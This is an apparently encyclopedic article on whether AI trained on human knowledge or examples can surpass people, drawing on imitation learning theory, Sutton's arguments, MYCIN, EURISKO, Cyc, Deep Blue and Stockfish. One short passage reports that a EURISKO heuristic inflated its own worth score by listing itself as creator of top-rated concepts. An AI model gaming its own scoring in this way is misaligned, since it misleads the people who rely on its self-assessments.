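# Can AI surpass the human performance it learns from?

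## The argument that AI cannot surpass the people it learns from

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their ability from people, through rules that experts write or through training on records of what people did and wrote. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can become better than the people it learns from. Suppose, for example, that engineers train a chess model only to predict each player's next move in millions of games between club players. A model that predicted perfectly would blunder wherever the players blundered, so it seems bound to play no better than they do.

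According to the ceiling argument, a system built from human knowledge or human examples cannot exceed the human performance recorded in them. Ada Lovelace made a precursor of this argument in 1843, when she objected that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform.

### How ability gets into a system

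The oldest way to give a program an ability is to write explicit knowledge into it by hand, as facts, rules or evaluation formulas. A medical program might have a rule that links two test results to a particular infection, and a chess program might have a formula that counts a queen as nine pawns. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) called the craft of building such programs knowledge engineering. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defined the products of this craft, expert systems, as programs that use explicit representations of knowledge to achieve expert-level performance, which makes expert performance the goal.

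Imitation learning replaces written rules with examples. Engineers collect pairs of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a person took in it, then train a model to produce the same action in that situation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the expert as having a policy, π_e, which gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. The learner uses the recorded pairs to approximate π_e. The most common version adjusts the model's own policy, π, to maximize the sum of log π(*a*|*s*) over all the recorded pairs. This sum does not depend on how good the actions were, so the model learns to give high probability to whatever the person did.

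Learning to predict the next word of human text is also imitation learning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the word the writer chose next. A base model is a language model that has had this training but no reinforcement learning yet.

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of the right action. The system tries something and receives a number, the reward, and training makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. In chess the reward can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and nobody has to say which moves were good. In self-play the system also produces its own training data by playing against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But according to *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reinforcement learning can need millions of interactions before it performs satisfactorily. A chess program can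 play that many games against itself, but that many trials are impractical for a robot arm that a person must reset after every attempt.

Ability can also come from computation done when a model is used. In search, the model generates and compares many possible continuations before a decision is made. Search works best with a verifier, a procedure that judges an attempt without relying on a human answer, such as the rules of a game, a test suite for software or a proof checker. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in ten. Over ten independent attempts, it produces at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and a verifier can pick that answer out. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

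### The premises

For hand-written rules, the ceiling argument runs as follows.

1. People write every fact, rule and formula in the program.
2. They can write down only what they know, and only the part of it that they can put into words.
3. Nothing else enters. The program merely applies what they wrote.
4. Therefore the program performs at best as well as the people who wrote it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that people were severely limited in what they could put into words. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1986) described expertise as the last of five stages in learning a skill, and argued that the builders of expert systems had misunderstood it, because real experts do not work by rules. If they were right, the rules an expert dictates describe the expert's work poorly, and a program built on them should stop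 improving before it matches the expert.

The claim that nothing else enters looks weaker. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than its programmers. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to the machine doing some of the same things the programmers did at the board, such as considering how the game might continue, but much faster and more accurately. Although a programmer's skill limits what each rule contains, it does not obviously limit the results a machine can get by applying the rule to millions of positions.

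For imitation, the argument has the same shape.

1. The data record only human performance.
2. The best possible learner merely reproduces the data.
3. Nothing else enters: no reward, no search, no verifier, no feedback from the world.
4. Therefore the trained system performs at best as well as the people in the data.

The premise about reproduction can be made exact for SPIN, a 2024 training method in which a language model competes with earlier versions of itself, using a fixed set of example answers as the standard. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that the simplest variant of SPIN minimises the total variation distance between the model's policy and the policy behind the examples. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two policies give to each answer. It is zero only when the policies are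 identical, so perfect training would produce a copy of the policy behind the examples, and that policy's performance sets the ceiling. Although the model competes with itself, this is imitation learning because the score measures resemblance to the examples rather than the result of a game.

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) models when a computer that learns from one person stays at that person's level. In his model, a question is a list of yes-or-no attributes, and the right answer is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The person sees some questions with their true answers and estimates the weights. The computer then trains on what the person writes down. If the person records every observation, and the computer starts from the same assumptions about which weights are likely, it arrives at the same estimates and gives the person's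 answer to every question, errors included. If the person records only some of the observations, the computer does worse on average.

The ceiling argument is a theorem under narrow conditions: a single person to learn from, no random errors, and shared starting assumptions. Cunningham lists five ways imitation can outperform people when these conditions are relaxed. The simplest is that random errors cancel when a model averages over many people.

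The premise that the data record only human performance also does not always hold. An astronomer's logbook is a human document, but the positions in it are facts about planets, and a model that learns to predict the entries is learning at least as much about planets as about astronomers. The premise is weakest for weather models, which are trained on measurements of the atmosphere. A chess model trained only on human games is relevant to a separate premise, that the best learner merely reproduces its data. Programs that learn Go by self-play, or that send their proofs to a checker, do not meet the condition that the model uses nothing but human data. For these programs, the question is how much self-play or checking contributed and how much the human data did.

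### How strongly researchers put it

*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of how robots learn to handle objects, states the argument bluntly, describing human demonstrations as "an upper bound that the policy cannot exceed". It proposes adding a measure of performance, so that the robot can improve on something other than its resemblance to the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write more cautiously that the learner is "not in general intended to outperform the expert", which describes a design goal and doesn't establish what is possible. They also list exceptions, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses the demonstrations to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. It then pursues that goal by trial and error instead of copying the expert's actions, and sometimes gets better results than the expert.

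*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known text in this debate, and people often cite it for this argument, though it makes a different one. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first and satisfies them, but the system later "plateaus", and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s, and deep learning later continued the trend.

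A plateau need not be at human level. The early speech programs stalled far below it, and Sutton's history does not rule out a hand-built system that stalls above it. His claim is about which line of research wins over the decades. The essay also does not reject all use of human data, since the winning speech recognisers learned from "huge training sets" of people talking.

Six years later, Sutton went further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. Near the start, they write that imitating people "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important fields. Later, discussing the language models of the day and their training on human feedback, they drop the qualifications "in isolation," "likely," and "many" and write that "agents cannot go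 beyond existing human knowledge."

They give several reasons, not all of which support the strong version. They argue that the supply of high-quality human data is running out and that progress from it is slowing. That would explain a slowdown at any level of performance, above or below the human one. They add that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing data. This is true by definition, but a mathematician's library doesn't contain her next theorem either, and it still helps her prove it. Their best argument is historical. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got from one way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments, and an agent that cannot do the same becomes, in their phrase,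 "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This argument depends on whether progress always needed new evidence from the world. The case that it did is strong for physics but much weaker for mathematics, where much of the progress comes from working out what the axioms already imply.

Silver and Sutton argue that the ceiling also applies to some reinforcement learning. Companies commonly train language models on rewards from human raters, who judge an answer before anyone has seen what it leads to. Silver and Sutton write that such rewards usually create "an impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They want grounded rewards instead, which measure consequences. People can still supply these rewards. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, while an expert who scores the recipe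 after only reading it does not.

Yet people often recognise good work that they could not do themselves, so a limit set by human judgement can be well above what people produce. Cunningham points to an experiment in which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used human ratings of summaries to train a model to summarise texts. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham has doubts about the comparison because the raters had explicit criteria and, as far as he could tell, nobody had paid the human writers to meet them. Even so, the result suggests that the limit Silver and Sutton describe depends on what people can recognise rather than on what they can do.

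### Is a language model an exception to the lesson or an example of it?

Large language models use computation on an enormous scale, as Sutton recommended, but they use it to learn from what people have written. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton left open whether they are an instance of his lesson, because they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more example of methods built on human knowledge falling behind in the long run.

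Patel countered that the two could be combined, with imitation giving the model a reasonable starting point, so that it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning improving it from there. Sutton first replied that next-word prediction has no ground truth, meaning no fact that settles whether an action was right, because it only records what a person did say. Without a right answer, he argued, nothing can count as prior knowledge. But he granted that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof, which concedes a good part of Patel's case. He also replied that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but has always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into it. He offered this as speculation about researchers' psychology, which falls far short of proving that the combination must hit a ceiling. Later in the conversation, he called the bitter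 lesson an empirical observation about 70 years that need not hold for the next 70. Silver has meanwhile founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a learner that uses no imitation, as its investors Huang and Lin describe in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

The computational linguist Anna Rogers draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same awkward fit. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) argues that large language models (LLMs) work because of the scale of human data and not just of computation. Sutton's essay was about the knowledge that researchers build into their systems, which left a loophole for the knowledge in the training data. The analogy with games hides this loophole because a chess program can generate any number of games, from whatever positions it needs, at almost no expense, while texts have to be written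 by people and engineers must use the ones that exist. Text generated by a model does not help, in her view, because that model depends on the same human knowledge. She even sees a new form of the old practice of rule-writing when developers select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks.

Rogers concludes that models unavoidably depend on people wherever human knowledge is a large part of what they are supposed to capture, as it is with language. She contrasts this with domains that consist only of physics or abstract logic. This contrast matters more for the ceiling argument than her disagreement with Sutton does, because depending on human data does not necessarily limit a system to human level. A system may need an enormous amount of human text to get started and still surpass the people who wrote it wherever something other than people can verify its answers.

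### What counts as surpassing people

"Superhuman" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them. Cunningham separates four by comparing errors. Take the gap between an answer and the truth, square it, and average the squares over all questions. A computer can then have a smaller error than

- the average person, meaning the average of everybody's errors (he calls this weak);
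- the pooled answer of a crowd, meaning the error of everybody's average answer (medium);
- the best single person (strong);
- the best person on each question, who may be somebody different every time (super-strong).

An invented example shows how far apart these lie. Three people guess the weights of two crates, each of which weighs 100 kilograms.

| | First crate | Second crate | Mean squared error |
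|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 101 | 110 | 50.5 |
| Ben | 110 | 101 | 50.5 |
| Carl | 98 | 92 | 34 |
| Average of the three guesses | 103 | 101 | 5 |
| Closest guess on each crate | 101 | 101 | 1 |

The average person's error is 45, the mean of 50.5, 50.5 and 34. A computer with an error of 40 would beat the average person but lose to Carl. With an error of 10, it would beat Carl but lose to the pooled guess. It would need an error below 1 to beat the best person on each crate. A program that only averaged the three guesses would outperform each guesser overall, using no information about the crates beyond their guesses.

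Cunningham notes that either the crowd or the best individual can be more accurate. If Carl were an expert who guessed 100 both times, his error would be zero, while the pooled error would rise to about 13 because the other two would raise the average. Averaging can occasionally meet the super-strong standard. If one person guesses 90 and another 110, their average is right and both of them are 10 off. A large crowd's average seldom meets this standard, because somebody will usually have come very close by skill or luck. Games need no error formula, because a match against the best living player directly shows whether the AI is better.

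All four comparisons require a correct answer that does not depend on human opinion, and some tasks have none. A sentence means what competent readers take it to mean, so a computer can be more consistent than a given reader but can hardly be right where all readers are wrong. Other tasks do have such an answer, but the test uses human labels in its place. A model that spots a dog in a benchmark photograph loses a point if every labeller missed the dog.

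A fifth standard is reaching a result that no person had reached, such as a proof of an open conjecture. Error comparisons cannot cover this case because there is no human answer or answer key to compare with, so a verifier, or experts working through the result line by line, must establish that it is correct. Taken literally, the standard is easy to meet, since a pocket calculator multiplying two arbitrary eight-digit numbers probably gives a result that nobody had written down before. Meeting it is significant only if capable people had wanted the result and tried to get it.

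## Hand-written knowledge: MYCIN, EURISKO and Deep Blue

If the ceiling argument holds anywhere, it should hold for programs whose knowledge people typed in by hand. Three such programs outperformed people at particular tasks between 1979 and 1997. They differ mainly in how much computation they added to that knowledge. MYCIN, which prescribed antibiotics, added almost none. EURISKO, which designed fleets for a war game, simulated thousands of battles, and the chess computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second.

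### MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. The choice of antibiotic is hard because treatment often has to start before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. MYCIN's knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules, 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through one that runs roughly as follows:

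> If the organism stains gram-negative, and it has the shape of a rod, and it grows in air, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

The Gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into two large groups, and the Enterobacteriaceae are a family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (the conclusion is certainly false) and +1 (certainly true). The expert who supplied the rule chose this number to express how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

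Facts about the patient carry certainty factors too. Suppose the doctor is sure of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the rod shape (0.8) and less sure that the organism grows in air (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of the three, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions hold. It multiplies this by the rule's own certainty factor, 0.8, and records the conclusion with a certainty of 0.48. MYCIN treats a condition at 0.2 or below as false and ignores the rule. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN adds half of the difference between 0.48 and 1, which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

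MYCIN picks the rules to try by backward chaining, starting from the goal and looking for rules that could establish it. Under its top rule, if the patient has an organism that requires therapy, the program lists the drugs that might work and chooses the best. At the start it has no organism on record, so it looks up the rules that bear on this condition. One is that an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease, and another is that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule infers which part of the body a culture came from, so the program asks the doctor and uses the answer to evaluate the earlier conditions in the chain. If the answer makes one of a rule's conditions false, the program drops that rule and any questions that only that rule needed.

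This is a kind of search, but MYCIN searches through rules and never simulates what a drug would do to a patient.

A first test of the program, on blood infections, was hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) described a better test. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. Eight people at Stanford read a written summary of each patient and prescribed a treatment. Five were faculty specialists in infectious disease, and the others were a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. They could use textbooks and had no time limit. MYCIN worked from the same summaries, and the treatments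 the hospital's doctors had given served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if it was equivalent to the evaluator's own choice or a reasonable alternative to it.

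| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
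| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65%. The nine human prescribers scored between 30% and 62.5%, and the faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best individual by two ratings out of 80. The significance test that Yu and colleagues report rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good (p < 0.01), but it does not show that MYCIN was better than the top faculty member. The hospital's doctors matched MYCIN on the number of cases that satisfied a majority of raters, but they did so by prescribing broadly. In six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

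The ratings also measure agreement among specialists as much as good medicine. For one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, and so did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. The only measure that did not depend on opinion was whether the drugs would have worked against the organism the laboratory eventually found. By that measure MYCIN was right in all ten cases, but so were three of the faculty specialists and the hospital's doctors.

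MYCIN tied with the best specialists partly because its rules combined the experience of several specialists with published cases and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals. On meningitis, this gave it more to draw on than most physicians had. Its knowledge was also up to date; the recommended treatment for one of the ten cases had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals.

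The program was also consistent. In the tuberculosis case, a subtle clue was that the patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission. A tired reader can easily overlook that, and five of the seven prescriptions that missed a treatable organism were for this case. Even a doctor who wrote the rules, if they remember each of five relevant checks 95% of the time, will make all five only 77% of the time.

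MYCIN added no new medical knowledge. Every rule came from a doctor, a journal or a hospital record, and a user could make the program display the rule behind any question it asked. A specialist with the whole rule base on paper and unlimited patience would have reached the same prescriptions. So the ceiling argument fails here if the ceiling is the performance of any one contributor, but nothing in the evaluation suggests that MYCIN rose above the contributors' pooled knowledge.

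The result counts against the view of Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who expected rules taken from experts to perform worse than the experts. But the test suited MYCIN, because both the program and the eight people at Stanford worked from written summaries. Someone else had already examined each patient and decided what to record. If expertise includes something that rules leave out, it is likely to be found in those two steps.

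### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, also at Stanford, wanted a program that would write some of its own rules. His first attempt, AM (Automated Mathematician), started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying a more general version of any concept that has few examples. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, but after about 200 discoveries the share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. AM began to define such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that his heuristics, which he had written for sets, were little use for the arithmetic AM had built out of sets. AM needed new heuristics as it worked but had no way to make them.

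EURISKO, which he conceived in 1976, stores a heuristic in the same format as any other concept, as a record with labelled slots. These include its conditions, its actions, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic that modifies concepts can therefore modify heuristics. For example, a rule for making something more specialised works on a type of spaceship or on another rule.

The spaceships come from Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. A ship has about 50 settings, such as armour, engines, fuel and weapons, each with roughly ten possible values. A fleet can have up to 100 ships, so no computer could try every combination. Battles depend mostly on the designs of the two fleets and need little tactical skill. As Lenat explains in *EURISKO*, he entered by hand 146 concepts from the rulebooks and a sensible starting fleet of 20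 large ships. The program then ran a loop.

1. It changes the current fleet, for example by adding ships or swapping a weapon.
2. It simulates a battle between two fleets, which takes between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It lists the differences between the winner and the loser, and drafts several general rules, any one of which would favour the winning design.
4. It checks these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survives, it designs new fleets that each follow one rule and break the others, and simulates battles between them.
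5. The surviving rule becomes a heuristic that guides later changes.

The changes were random at first. Then patterns emerged. For example, more ships and more armour both helped. The worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after many battles in which affordable armour stopped them completely. The most general heuristic was that the best value for a setting is usually close to an extreme, but not quite at it.

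Most entrants in the 1981 championship brought about 20 big, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had calculated that this kind of fleet was the best possible. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them of a single type that was slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Although it lost 15 ships and destroyed only five in a typical first exchange of fire, it still had 81 ships against 15. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and its opponent had one.

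The fleet also included a tiny, very agile ship that almost nothing could hit. The idea came from a simulated battle in which one side had only a lifeboat left and the other side could not destroy it. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that he could withdraw everything except this ship, repair the rest and start again as often as he liked. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

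The organisers banned repairs for 1982, among other changes to the rules, and published the final version only about a week before the tournament. Many of the specific designs were now useless, but most of the general heuristics still applied, and Lenat won again with a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would discontinue the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time, and he stayed away.

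Lenat wrote that most of what the program found were loopholes in the rules, and he did not present them as naval insight. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Capable players had wanted such results but had not found them. Lenat had not known them either, and had never played the game before the tournament.

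It is harder to say how much of the win belonged to the program. About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat read through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he spotted some good ones that it had rated too low and kept it from wasting time on faulty rules.

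Sceptics find 40% generous. Lenat had research to promote, and for decades nobody could check his account, because he never released the source code and later said he had kept no copy. They also suspect that the victories owed more to the game than to EURISKO. If fleet designs decide the battles and the rulebook is full of loopholes, anyone who simulates thousands of battles may find a strong fleet, even without heuristics that modify heuristics. Winning would have been easier still if opponents built their fleets to suit the game's story.

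After Lenat's death in 2023, a programmer found his files in a public archive of Stanford's old computers, and another enthusiast got EURISKO to run almost unchanged, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. So the program existed and worked, but we still can't tell from this who thought of what in 1981. Testing the suspicion about the game would take a different experiment, in which a simple program makes random changes to fleets under the 1981 rules. The dispute matters less for the ceiling argument than for Lenat's reputation, because on either account the winning designs came from simulated battles, not from anything people had known and written down.

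### Cyc

Lenat came to think that programs like AM and EURISKO stopped producing new ideas because they lacked common sense. Expert systems lacked it too. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) recounts that in the 1980s a program diagnosed Lenat's Chevrolet with measles. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called this weakness brittleness, meaning that software fails on problems its builders did not foresee.

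Their remedy was Cyc, a project to write down what everybody takes for granted. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people must be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such facts out because readers already know them. Once people had written enough common sense into Cyc by hand, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading texts and running experiments.

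In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and perhaps twice that. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) announced that it was ready for commercial use. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and judges the project a failure because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. The problem was the number of assertions rather than their cost, which was less than $7 each. Rules and assertions are not quite the same unit, but the first estimate was too low by a factor of about a hundred, and even 30 million assertions did not start the learning that was supposed to follow.

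The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sympathetic to the project. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, he argues that machines still need some way to represent common sense and reason about it, even if Cyc won't provide it. But Cyc fell far short of the people who wrote it. Any of them could do effortlessly what the program could not do with 30 million assertions. Of the hand-built systems here, Cyc comes closest to what the Dreyfus brothers predicted.

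### Deep Blue

A chess program doesn't need common sense, because the rules determine exactly which positions a move can lead to. Deep Blue won its six-game match against Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. The 1997 machine had 30 processing nodes with 16 specialised chess chips each, and it examined 200 million positions a second on average. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives Kasparov's rate as two positions a second.

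Deep Blue chose its moves by minimax search, which assumes that each side will play as well as it can. The method needs an evaluation function *e*, a formula that gives any position a score, with higher scores for positions that are better for the machine. The program looks ahead a certain number of turns, applies the formula to the positions at the end, and works backward. The value *v* of a position *p* is

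- *e*(*p*), if *p* is at the end of the look-ahead;
- the highest *v* among the positions one move away, if it is the machine's turn;
- the lowest *v* among the positions one move away, if it is the opponent's turn.

Suppose a chess machine scores positions with a formula that any beginner could write. The formula counts a pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, subtracts Black's total from White's, and scores checkmate by White as 1,000. The machine plays White and looks three turns ahead from a position where the two sides are level.

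| White's move | Black's reply | White's best next move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a guarded knight | Black takes the queen | Nothing to capture | −6 |
| Queen takes a guarded knight | Black does something else | Queen retreats | +3 |
| Rook takes a pawn | Black guards a second pawn | Nothing to capture | +1 |
| Rook takes a pawn | Black does something else | Rook takes the second pawn | +2 |
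| Knight gives check and attacks a rook | King steps aside | Knight takes the rook | +5 |
| Knight gives check and attacks a rook | King goes into the corner | Checkmate | +1,000 |

Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so the three moves are worth −6, +1 and +5, and the machine gives check with the knight. If the program had looked only at the position after its own first move, the scores would have been +3, +1 and 0, and it would have chosen the first move and lost its queen for a knight. Chess players call the knight's attack on two pieces at once a fork. The formula has no term for forks, and the program found this one by applying the rules of chess and looking ahead.

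The number of positions grows quickly with depth. With about 35 legal moves in each position, six turns lead to 1.8 billion positions. Deep Blue used alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice. Suppose the machine has found that the knight check is worth +5. Once it finds a Black reply to the queen's capture that leads to −6, it can ignore Black's other replies, because the capture is already worse than the check. If the program examines the best moves first, pruning cuts the 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000 without changing the result.

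Deep Blue's real evaluation function had about 8,000 features. Its designers took some from chess books, added others to address known weaknesses of chess computers, and set most of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters. The function was still crude compared with Kasparov's judgment, but Deep Blue only had to apply it to positions at the end of a long look-ahead. If a combination wins a rook eight turns from now, a program that searches that far can detect the gain just by counting the pieces.

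In three minutes, a typical time for one move, Deep Blue could apply its formula to 36 billion positions. A person who helped write the formula would need about 570 years to work through the same positions at two a second, Kasparov's rate. The premise that a system uses only what people wrote is therefore false for Deep Blue, which also used the exact consequences of billions of moves.

A margin of one point over six games does not prove much about who was stronger, and Schaeffer thought the human champions deserved admiration for holding out so long. Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, is now clearly stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. The 1997 match is also poor evidence of how much speed alone contributed. Deep Thought, the predecessor that beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988, examined about 700,000 positions a second. Deep Blue was nearly 300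 times as fast, but it also had a much richer evaluation function.

### Stockfish drops its hand-written formula

Hand-written evaluation functions stayed at the top of computer chess for two more decades. Stockfish used one until August 2020, when its developers added a small neural network that scores a position from the placement of its pieces. They left the search unchanged. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 fast games, in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is 63% of the points, or a gain of about 93 on the Elo scale, which converts expected scores between two players into a rating difference. A second test, at a slower pace, found a gain of 89.

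Stockfish 12, the first release with the network switched on by default, followed within weeks. Its developers expected it to win at least ten times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 11 as it lost. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports an estimated gain of 130 points, which includes the effect of retuning the rest of the program around the network. The developers kept the old formula as an option until August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the project's documentation in *SF wiki exploration*, which means it would have scored about 19% against the network. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without any hand-written evaluation.

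The network first learned from the hand-written formula combined with search. The developers trained it on the program's own scores for millions of positions, which came from a search of moderate depth. The network learned to estimate in one step what the formula had needed a look-ahead to find, and Stockfish then ran its usual search with that better estimate. Training the network to copy the formula's score for each position without any search would have gained nothing, except perhaps speed. More recent versions use another source of training data. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers rescored hundreds of billions of training positions with a network from Leela, a chess program that learned by self-play.

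Stockfish's hand-written formula reached a plateau, as Sutton would have predicted, and a method that made more use of computation overtook it. By then, Stockfish was already far better than the best human players. The formula limited how good Stockfish could become, but that limit was unrelated to how well its authors played chess.

### The cost of rules and the need for a simulator

MYCIN's rules covered blood infections and meningitis, and each new area of medicine required more interviews, more rules and another evaluation. The rules also needed frequent revision as journals published new findings. Yu and colleagues evaluated MYCIN on only ten patients because even that required each of their eight specialists to study ten complicated cases and rate 100 prescriptions. Deep Blue's builders had a manageable job because they had to encode only chess knowledge, but its chips and nearly everything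 in its evaluation function were useless for anything else.

EURISKO was meant to avoid the labor of writing rules by hand, and it worked best where a simulation could test the rules it made. In mathematics it had no simulated battles to test them. Lenat gave it about 200 mathematical concepts, and in 500 hours it examined another thousand, of which 200 seemed interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that great mathematicians had left little to discover in the field.

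Another difficulty was that EURISKO's worth scores came largely from its own rules, and could go wrong in ways that a lost battle would have exposed. Johnson reports that during one run, the worth of a new heuristic kept rising, as if the program had made an important find. The heuristic only looked for the concepts with the highest scores and entered its own name as their creator.

A simulator helps only as far as it matches what people care about. Traveller's rulebook fully defined the game, so a loophole that won in simulation also won in the tournament, but Lenat expected little of what worked in the game to carry over to real ships. Chess is also fully defined by its rules, so Stockfish's developers can test a change in tens of thousands of games before they accept it. MYCIN's builders could not treat the same patient twice. To find out whether a different antibiotic would have worked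 better, they would have needed an accurate enough simulation of the infection, and in the 1970s nobody knew how to write one.

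## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero is a program for the board game Go that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in October 2017. It trained without any human games, starting with random moves and playing millions of games against itself. Within three days it was far stronger than the program that had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, who developed AlphaGo Zero, warn in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data may "impose a ceiling on the performance" of systems that learn to replicate it. They cite a 1980s book on expert systems by Douglas Lenat and two colleagues for this point.

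### Earlier programs that learned from their own games

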